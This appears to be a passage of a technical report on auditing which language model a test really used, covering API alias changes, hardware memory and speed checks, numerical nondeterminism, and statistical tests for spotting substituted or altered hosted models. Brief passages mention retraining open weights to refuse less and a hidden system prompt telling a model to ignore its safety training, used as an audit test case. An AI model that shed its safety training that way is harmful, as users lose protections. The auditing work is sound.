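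The safeguards can differ too. In its entry for 13 November 2026, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes web search, file input, voice and safety as parts of the app that work with the model, and offers them to API customers, who have to switch them on. This implies that earlier API customers didn't get the full set. But API replies in 2025 may still have been filtered, because DeepSeek's description of its filter refers only to its "official services", which could include the API. Testers who need unfiltered replies are better off using the weights, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did instead of using developers' APIs.

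Testing the weights shows what a user can get by running the files without going through the developer's service. The results may still understate the risk, because anyone who has the files can also retrain the model to refuse less. A low rate of unsafe replies from the original weights reflects well on DeepSeek's training, but a determined person could still get unsafe replies from a modified copy.

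### What `deepseek-reasoner` referred to

API customers choose a model by putting its name in each request. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point at a new model without customers changing their requests. When DeepSeek released R1, API customers reached it through the alias `deepseek-reasoner`, which stayed in use for about a year and a half.

| From | Model behind `deepseek-reasoner` | Days in 2025 |
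|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 128 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 85 |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, thinking mode | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking mode | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 31 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking mode | – |

For the May update, DeepSeek (2025) told customers that there was "No change to API usage", so a test program would switch to the new model with no edit to its code. In August, V3.1 combined reasoning and ordinary chat in one model. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an email to developers, said that the API had been "fully upgraded" and that older models would be retired.

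A paper that says only "we tested `deepseek-reasoner` in 2025" could therefore be about any of six models. If the test took place on a random day that year after R1's release, there is a 37% chance (128 days out of 346) that it used the original R1, and a 62% chance that it used either version of R1. Knowing the month narrows this down, but not always to one model. A test that ran from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have used three models, so its average score would not describe any one of them.

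The last change also moved the alias to a much smaller model. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token, according to DeepSeek (2026), while R1 had 671 billion, with 37 billion active. DeepSeek's flagship by then was V4-Pro, but customers had to request it by name. Someone still using the old alias in May 2026 might have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's best model had become worse, because the alias no longer led to that model. DeepSeek planned to switch the alias off on 24 July 2026.

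In December 2025, DeepSeek identified one short-lived model, V3.2-Speciale, more clearly by offering it at a separate address that contained the model's name and an expiry date, 15 December. A test that recorded the full address would be easy to attribute to that model, even after the service had closed.

### Changed delivery and replaced models

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a hosted model can change under the same name. In version drift, the model stays the same, but the provider changes how it is delivered, such as the infrastructure, the default settings or a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, shuts it down or redirects requests to another one.

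Providers have documented both version drift and product drift. Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, which is version drift. Refusal tests from before and after that date could give different results even though the weights were identical. Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026, which is product drift. Every change in the `deepseek-reasoner` table is also product drift. Adding a keyword to DeepSeek's filter would be version drift, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out when it happened.

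Facchini also measured how much one closed model's behaviour changed in a year. Facchini asked models to decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` received byte-identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, 5,400 each time. OpenAI offers this model as a fixed version, which is why its name includes a date.

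The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the investment amount. Taken together, the nine effects in the study changed by more than chance would explain ($p = 0.005$), though no single effect passed the study's strictest test. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the preference was 0.38, so the change over the year was probably more than variation between runs.

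The replies don't show what caused the change. OpenAI says that it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect outputs, but no document links such an alteration to this result. OpenAI could also have replaced the model without announcing it, so Facchini claims only that requests using that name returned something different. For the 2025 evidence, the program didn't save the model name that the service reports with each reply, so the attribution depends on the code that sent the requests.

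Recording that name is useful, but it isn't proof because the provider writes it. Notice periods don't solve the problem either. The providers in the study promised zero to six months' notice, and in both cases Facchini could check, customers got three months instead of the promised six.

Testers can keep the files of an open-weight model, so they can repeat a test even after a hosted service withdraws the model. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-request service in May 2026, so Facchini could not repeat the earlier test there, though anyone with a copy of the weights still could.

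Testing the successor would not have been a substitute. In Facchini's study, V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. V4-Pro funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. Someone who relied on the V3.1 result would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts, but in V4-Pro it was largely in the decision to invest.

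### When the hosted model was not the released one

A developer can also host a model before releasing its weights. On 12 August 2026, Willison (2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*) found that the new version of V4 Pro was available only through an API, and couldn't confirm that DeepSeek would publish its weights. The weights for April's V4 Pro were already public, so a reader who downloaded "DeepSeek V4 Pro" to check an early result for the new version would have got the older checkpoint. By mid-September, Facchini was testing the August version through Together AI.

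The hosted version of Llama 4 Maverick was a variant tuned for a different purpose from the downloadable weights. When Meta released the weights in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. That score was near the top of the ranking. Meta stated in its announcement that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score, but this was easy to miss.

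LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Meta confirmed it was a chat-optimised variant. When LMArena tested the released weights, they ranked far lower. The 1417 was a real result, but it was not a reliable measure of the model people could download.

It is hard to tell which model some testers of Reflection 70B used in September 2024. Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, said the model was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and presented it as the best open-weight model in the world. Testers who downloaded the weights couldn't reproduce the scores he reported. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some of them access to a private API, where the model did better. Users then posted replies from the API that suggested it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company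 Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this and later traced some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code.

Whichever account is right, the private API's results were never good evidence about the downloadable weights. Testers could not independently check which weights the API was running, and the downloadable files, which they could check, performed worse.

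## What memory and speed reveal about which model was run

Testers who run a model on their own hardware can misidentify it, but the hardware limits which model it could be. The weights have to fit in the machine's memory, and the machine has to read many of them again for every token it generates. A reader can therefore rule out some claims about the model by doing simple arithmetic on the hardware description, without seeing the model's files or replies.

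### How much memory a model needs

If a model has $N$ parameters and the file uses an average of $b$ bits for each, the memory it needs in bytes is

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8} + C + O$$

Here $C$ is the cache that holds intermediate results for the conversation, and $O$ is the engine's working space. For a large model with short prompts, the weights take up most of the total.

At its native 8 bits, R1 needs 671 GB for its weights. A server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators (the chips that do the model's arithmetic) has 8 × 80 = 640 GB of memory, too little even before counting the cache. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB. vLLM's recipe for *DeepSeek-R1* therefore lists eight H200s for the 8-bit weights, or four of the newer B200s for a 4-bit copy.

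Published file sizes are a good check on the rule.

| Model | Parameters | Bits | Calculated size | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | about 700 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit copy | 671 billion | 16 | 1,342 GB | 1.3 TB |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8.19 billion | 4 | 4.1 GB | 5.2 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 594 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4.25 | 1,488 GB | 1,560 GB |

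The figure for R1 is an estimate based on Academic Torrents' *DeepSeek-R1 model weights*, which lists 163 files, most of them 4.30 GB. The download is larger than 671 GB partly because it includes the 14-billion-parameter add-on module. The sizes for V3 and the 8B model come from Ollama, and the size for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Kimi K3 uses an extra quarter of a bit per weight because MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights.

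The 4-bit files are all larger than calculated because some parts are stored at higher precision. Kimi K3's files, for example, mix MXFP4 with 16-bit numbers, as a user explains on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. Calculating from the advertised number of bits therefore usually gives a minimum size, which reduces the risk of wrongly rejecting a claim that a model fit in a given amount of memory.

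The rule also works in reverse. Dividing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB by its 2.8 trillion parameters gives about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the release can't be 8-bit. But the parameter count has to be right. Hugging Face shows "397B params" for NVIDIA's 4-bit copy of R1-0528, probably because it counts a byte that holds two 4-bit weights as one parameter. At 4 bits each, that count gives 199 GB for a model that needs at least 336 GB.

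### The memory for the conversation

The cache grows with the length of the conversation, so a report of a long-document test should give the context length. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that when a server splits Kimi K3 over eight accelerators, each one needs about 54 MB of memory per conversation, plus about 27 KB per token. A 10,000-token conversation therefore adds about 0.3 GB to each accelerator, while a million-token one adds about 27 GB.

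In a deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user described running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s. The weights took up 102.75 GB on each GPU, and the engine had set aside 7.95 GB for the cache, enough for 308,608 tokens. Kimi K3 supports about a million tokens, but nobody could have tested it on prompts that long in that configuration. The cloud company Hyperstack served the full million on 32 H100s. An H100 has less memory than an H200, but each one held only about 49 GB of weights.

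A setup can also fail when the total memory looks sufficient. The same user first tried vLLM on the 16 H200s, and a loading fault made the weights take up 130 GB per accelerator instead of about 98 GB. That left room for only 22,016 tokens by vLLM's estimate. Doubling the number of accelerators barely helped, because each one still loaded about 127 GB.

### How fast a model can write

To write one token, the machine has to read every active weight from memory. If it can read $B$ bytes per second and the model has $N_a$ active parameters, the speed of a single conversation in tokens per second is at most

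$$v_{\max} = \frac{B}{N_a \times b / 8}$$

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so at 8 bits the machine reads 37 GB for each token. Eight H200s, at 4.8 terabytes per second each, read 38.4 terabytes per second, which gives a limit of about 1,040 tokens per second.

Apple's Mac Studio desktop with the M3 Ultra chip has been available with 512 GB of memory, which it reads at 819 GB per second. The 8-bit weights don't fit in that memory, but Ollama's 404 GB copy does. That copy averages 4.8 bits per parameter, so the desktop has to read about 22 GB for each token and can't generate more than about 37 tokens per second.

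Real servers are much slower than the limit. *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes how NVIDIA engineers tuned R1 for a single conversation on eight B200s, each of which reads about 8 terabytes per second. They stored most of the experts' weights at 4 bits and the attention layers at 16. Even if every active weight had taken 16 bits, the limit would have been 865 tokens per second. R1 generated 111 tokens per second before the engineers set it up to predict several tokens at once.

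LMSYS also found that, with Kimi K3, starting hundreds of small calculations and passing results between accelerators took up much of the time. Its engineers raised the speed from 44 to 113 tokens per second by improving only the software. The user with 16 H200s got only 16.8 tokens per second, which they blamed on having to convert MXFP4 weights that H200s can't use directly. A low speed is therefore poor evidence that a tester ran a larger model than they claimed.

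The limit can still be informative on small machines. A user ran a 4-bit copy of MiMo-V2.5, a 310-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on two of NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktops. *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair* reports a speed of 22.3 tokens per second. Each Spark reads 273 GB per second, so the pair couldn't exceed 3.5 tokens per second if it had to read all 310 billion parameters for each token. The measured speed is possible only because MiMo-V2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which doesn't use all its parameters for each token.

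For the same reason, a smaller model isn't always faster. DeepSeek's 70B student isn't divided into experts, so the machine reads its whole 43 GB file for each token, almost twice as much as it reads for the 404 GB copy of R1. On the Mac Studio the student's limit is 19 tokens per second. If a tester reported 25 tokens per second on that desktop, the model could have been R1 but not the 70B student, unless the tester had used one of the shortcuts described below.

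### "We ran DeepSeek-R1 on a laptop"

Most laptops have between 8 and 128 GB of memory. Ollama's standard copy of R1 needs 404 GB, and even a 2-bit copy that another user uploaded to Ollama's library needs 244 GB. A copy that fit in 128 GB could average at most 1.5 bits per parameter, even with no memory left for the cache or the operating system. Ollama's default, the 5.2 GB distilled model, runs easily on a laptop. Without further details, a claim to have run R1 on a laptop almost certainly refers to a distilled model.

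Speed can confirm this. A laptop that reads 120 GB per second could generate up to 23 tokens per second with the 8B model, but no more than about five with the 404 GB copy of R1, even if it had enough memory. A report of 15 tokens per second on that laptop would fit the 8B model and rule out the 404 GB copy.

Someone could still run R1 on a laptop by leaving most of the weights on disk and reading them as needed. A fast laptop disk reads about 7 GB per second, so if all 22 GB of weights used for each token came from disk, each token would take just over three seconds. A 2,000-token reply would take almost two hours, and 500 such replies would take 37 days. The laptop could save some time by keeping frequently used experts in memory. Streaming from disk could therefore plausibly explain a demonstration with a few prompts, but not a safety test with hundreds of prompts finished in a week.

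Extreme quantisation can also make the claim true in a narrow sense, though such a copy's failures would be weak evidence about the released weights. A tester might also keep R1 in a large server's ordinary memory and use only one small graphics card, so a report that lists only the card could look impossible when it isn't.

### Several tokens from one reading of the weights

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass through its weights. If each pass produces an average of $k$ tokens, the speed limit becomes $k$ times higher. With three predictions per pass, NVIDIA's R1 produced 2.82 tokens per pass, and its speed rose from 111 to 253 tokens per second. With five, it produced 3.01 tokens per pass, but its speed fell to 239 tokens per second because checking the extra predictions took time.

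The gain from speculative decoding also depends on what the model is writing. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's speed on 16 accelerators rose from 118 to 370 tokens per second, with about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similar tasks but only 2.6 on creative writing. On the two Sparks, MiMo-V2.5 rose from 22.3 tokens per second to 27.6 for prose and 66.9 for JSON. An unexpectedly high speed may therefore be due to speculative decoding rather than a smaller model.

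Speculative decoding normally doesn't change what the main model tends to write, because the model rejects any guess that doesn't match its own choice. But NVIDIA got its top speed of 368 tokens per second with a looser check, which also accepted guesses that were merely among the more likely tokens while R1 was writing its chain of thought. R1's score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with 12,032 questions, fell from 84.0% to 81.2%, which is far more than chance would explain. Its AIME score rose from 68% to 74%, a difference of only two questions out of 30. Someone who tests R1 with this setting is using the right weights but gets a slightly different output distribution.

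Batching, or processing several conversations together, also produces more tokens each time the weights are read. On the 16 H200s, Kimi K3 wrote 16.8 tokens per second for one conversation and about 147 in total for 54 conversations, or fewer than three for each. If a report gave only the total, the machine would look almost nine times faster than it is for one person. A total above the limit for a single conversation is therefore not necessarily an error.

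The two techniques also interfere with each other. In OpenZeka's *Kimi K3 DGX B300 Inference Benchmark*, which used vLLM on one server, speculative decoding raised Kimi K3's speed from 101 to 188 tokens per second with one conversation, but lowered each user's speed from 27 to 11 tokens per second with 64 conversations.

### What a report should state

For this check to work, a report has to state the type and number of accelerators, the numerical precision, the context length and the speed of a single conversation. It should also mention speculative decoding, batching, and any weights held on disk or in ordinary memory. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* is a good example of how to report speed. It names a 4-bit checkpoint and gives the length of the prompts and replies, the number of guessed tokens, and the number of simultaneous requests (one).

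The table applies both rules to some possible claims about R1.

| Reported setup | Check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights on eight H100s | 671 GB needed, 640 GB available | False, unless other memory held part of the model |
| 4-bit copy on four B200s | At least 336 GB needed, about 720 GB available | Possible |
| 404 GB copy on a 512 GB desktop, 15 tokens per second | It fits, and the limit is 37 | Possible |
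| Same copy and desktop, 60 tokens per second | Above the limit | Needs speculative decoding, or was another model |
| "R1" on one 48 GB graphics card | Even the 2-bit copy needs 244 GB | Almost certainly a distilled model |

A reader who knew only that Arrieta and colleagues had used the last setup could have worked out that they hadn't tested the flagship.

A claim can pass the check and still be false. R1, R1-Zero and R1-0528 have the same size and number of active parameters, so memory and speed don't distinguish them from each other or from a copy retrained to refuse less. A server that can hold R1 can also run any of the distilled models, so a tester with eight H200s could still have typed the wrong tag and run one of those.

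### Speed says less about a remote endpoint

When a tester rents access to a model, the host usually doesn't say how many accelerators it uses or how many other customers share them. The tester therefore doesn't know the hardware's reading speed and can't calculate a limit.

The same model can run at very different speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists configurations on one type of accelerator that give each user from 30 to 200 tokens per second. At 200, each accelerator processes about a quarter as many tokens in total, so a host has to choose between speed and cost. Moonshot itself sold Kimi K2 Thinking in a standard version at 14 tokens per second and a Turbo version at 86.

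Differences between hosts can be larger still. Tom's Hardware's *DGX B200 Blackwell node sets world record, breaking over 1,000 TPS/user* reports that NVIDIA ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,038 tokens per second and the chip company SambaNova ran it at 792, while nine hosts were below 200. A tester with only these speeds might have guessed that the slow hosts were running a much larger model. A sudden change in one endpoint's speed is a reason to look more closely, but lighter traffic or a new inference engine could cause it as easily as a new model.

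### Why honest copies give different replies

Two servers with identical weights and settings can answer the same prompt differently, even with random sampling switched off (temperature zero). This happens because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

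A model does billions of such additions for each token. How the engine groups them depends on the type and number of accelerators and on how many requests it processes together. The grouping changes the probabilities slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Once the two replies differ by a word, the model computes each later token from different preceding text, and the replies drift apart.

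Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small models at temperature zero. They tested 12 setups, covering every combination of two accelerator types, two or four accelerators, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the setups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
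| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The distilled models vary more than the ordinary ones because they write long chains of thought, which give more chances for a near tie. AIME has only 30 questions, and its standard deviation of 9.15 points is about the same as that of the share of heads in 30 coin flips. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the variation is only about one point. Changing the hardware seems to act much like drawing a new random sample, so the differences should largely average out over many questions and repeated runs.

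A tester using a hosted service can see this effect without changing anything, because the batch changes as other customers' requests come and go. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, reports that most of the operations involved give the same result every time if the batch stays the same. Many people had blamed the random order in which parallel calculations finish. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the problem also affects services that run on other kinds of chips.

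He's team sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, according to slides from UNC Charlotte. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that all the replies shared their first 102 tokens before diverging. When the team rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. This change slows the engine, so a tester can't assume that hosts make it. Yuan and colleagues instead propose storing the weights at 16 bits but doing the arithmetic at 32.

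*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) studies models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another. It compares them on H100s and older A100s, at three precisions and with several batch sizes. As the title suggests, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers.

Some numerical differences are harmful. An early version of LMSYS's speculative decoding for Kimi K3 calculated one quantity with a slightly different formula from the main model's. The replies looked correct, but the values the model carries from token to token slowly drifted from the correct ones. LMSYS fixed this by reusing the stored values, which made the results identical to the last bit.

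A tester who runs each prompt once should therefore expect some replies to change between servers, including a few refusals where two options for the first word were almost equally likely. A single different reply isn't evidence that a host has swapped the model. Two versions of a model may also both assign high probability to the same first hundred words, so a long identical opening doesn't rule out a swap.

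## Testing an endpoint's outputs against a trusted copy

A tester who rents a model can't inspect its files or hardware, but can compare its replies with those of a trusted copy. Even identical copies of a model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the tester needs a two-sample test. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and the trusted copy, then calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. If that probability is below a chosen limit, usually 5%, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the trusted copy.

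That limit is also the false-alarm rate, the share of honest endpoints the test flags by mistake. The power of a test is the share of altered endpoints it catches. A test that never flags anything has no false alarms but catches no altered endpoints, so a reader needs both figures.

### Why asking the model its name is not evidence

Asking the endpoint which model it is can't replace comparing outputs, though it would be much easier, because a model can't look up its own weights. It can only repeat what was in its training data or system prompt. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open-weight models about their identity 500 times each. The replies gave at most a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the models were asked for parameter counts or quantisation, fewer than 5% of their answers were right.

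The team then added a system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally identified themselves that way. A host could do the same with one line. A distilled model might also call itself DeepSeek-R1 without such a prompt, because it was trained on R1's text.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only the text of the replies. It checks whether the endpoint's replies resemble the reference replies as closely as replies from a single source resemble each other. For two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token, up to a maximum length $L$:

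$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

A function that scores similarity in this way is called a kernel. If $p$ and $p'$ are two independent replies from the reference, and $q$ and $q'$ are two from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint answers with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference replies share two words, and so do the two endpoint replies. The four mixed pairs share 1, 0, 0 and 1 words, an average of 0.5. The estimated MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

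To find out whether 3 is a large value, the tester can pool the four replies, split them into two pairs in every possible way, and recalculate the value for each split. This is a permutation test. The three possible splits give 3, 0 and −3 (an estimate from so few replies can be negative). The real grouping gives the highest value, but it would do so by chance one time in three, so four replies are too few to settle the question. Ten replies from each side can be split in 92,378 ways, and a computer normally tries about a thousand of them at random. The tester flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the splits give a value at least as high as the real one.

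This kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences. If the reference outputs "the cat" and "a dog" equally often, and the endpoint outputs "the dog" and "a cat" equally often, each word is equally common at each position in both sets of replies, and the MMD is zero. Other kernels would eventually detect any difference, but they need far more replies. One of them counts only identical replies, and a small sample of long replies may contain no matches.

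Gao and colleagues tested the method on five Llama and Mistral models, which had to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies. (A watermarked copy favours certain words so that its owner can recognise its text later.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not.

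Many hosts return text but not tokens, so the tester must compare replies character by character, which lowers the test's statistical power. Among 13 models, the test still distinguished every pair every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

### The audit of summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving one of four Llama models, and flagged 11. To be fair to the hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They also set a stricter limit of 1% on the false-alarm rate, so they would expect fewer than one false alarm if all 31 endpoints served one of those versions.

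All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. The endpoints from Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the team shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. In one published example, Perplexity's replies kept giving the same publisher and year for a book, while the replies from Meta's weights varied. The right weights could produce that pattern at a lower temperature than the tester requested, so the difference doesn't mean that Perplexity had swapped the model.

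MMD is also only a moderate predictor of lost ability. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. The audit is two years old and covers models that few people still test, so its results aren't a good reason to trust or avoid any of these hosts today.

### Ranking each reply among the trusted copy's

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, and a suspicious host could notice the repetition. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the endpoint only once, using real questions that people had asked ChatGPT. The trusted copy answers each question 100 times.

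The tester then scores every reply by finding each token's rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, where the most likely token has rank 1. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so a four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4, or about 0.27. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 60 of the trusted copy's 100 replies, it gets a relative rank of 0.6. The tester breaks ties at random.

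If the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, its relative ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far $n$ ranks, sorted from lowest to highest as $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(n)}$, depart from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.023, which is no cause for suspicion. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.62, and an endpoint that matches the trusted copy would exceed roughly 0.45 only one time in 20. These high ranks mean that the endpoint's outputs repeatedly include words to which the trusted copy assigns low probability. Ranks bunched near zero would suggest that the endpoint's temperature is too low.

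Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test on quantised copies of three small models, using 100 endpoint replies for each. They mixed the copy's replies with the original's in every proportion from 0% to 100%, and averaged each test's power over those proportions. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an average power near 0.05 is no better than chance.

| Quantised copy | Rank test | MMD test |
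|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test did somewhat better on 4-bit copies, but neither test was much use on 8-bit ones. Both were good at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training, with scores of at least 0.75.

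Zhu and colleagues also tried the tests on a few real endpoints. On Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged Mistral-7B every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

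Many differences between hosts are harmless, such as a missing space. One host may apply a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words, and another may add a short system prompt. Both serve the right weights, but a sensitive enough test will flag them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the replies could have come from the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 reasonable configurations.

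The method relies on a difference between an honest change of settings and partial substitution, in which a host sends some requests to a cheaper model. A changed setting makes all the replies a little more or less typical of the claimed model, while partial substitution adds a few very untypical replies.

The tester runs each reply through a trusted copy of the claimed model. At each position $t$, the surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so unlikely tokens have high values. If the reply really came from the model, the surprisal should on average equal its expected value $H_t$, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. At temperature $T$, the whole reply gets the score

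$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The tester doesn't know the host's temperature, so a program chooses the $T$ that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings on the scores. The tester then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the team generated replies with the trusted copy under every reasonable configuration and used the highest count that any configuration would normally produce. In the three harder settings, the limit was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

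Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest from the hosts' published information and a short check of the temperature setting. The endpoints served two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, the test flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. To measure power, they replaced 10% of the claimed model's replies with another model's. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, with a median of 0.99. Under the same broad definition of honesty, the team's adapted versions of the rank and MMD tests detected none of the 10% mixtures that the team tried.

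The closest substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When an outside host served it, the test caught it 33% of the time on short replies and 69% on long ones. When the long replies came from the developer's own platform, the test almost never caught it, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. A pass therefore doesn't reliably show that a host has upgraded to the latest release.

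Whether an endpoint counts as honest also depends on which configurations are on the list of reasonable ones. When the team left penalties out of the list as a test, the failure rate of the developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8 rose from 3.5% to 27% on short replies. The list includes 8-bit or 4-bit copies, so the method is designed to tolerate quantisation, and endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short replies. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of the time on short replies and 99% on long ones, although it may have served exactly the right weights.

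### Fingerprints from random choices

The rank test and API-TAIL score replies with the trusted copy's token probabilities, so the tester normally has to run that copy. Model Equality Testing needs only text from the reference, so the reference can be another endpoint that the tester trusts. Fingerprinting methods, which record how a model tends to answer simple questions, also need only text. Some of these questions ask for a random choice, because language models favour certain answers and the favourites differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

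The full set has ten such tasks, including random letters, colours and cities, in four languages. Bruckner compares two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where $M$ is the average of the two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

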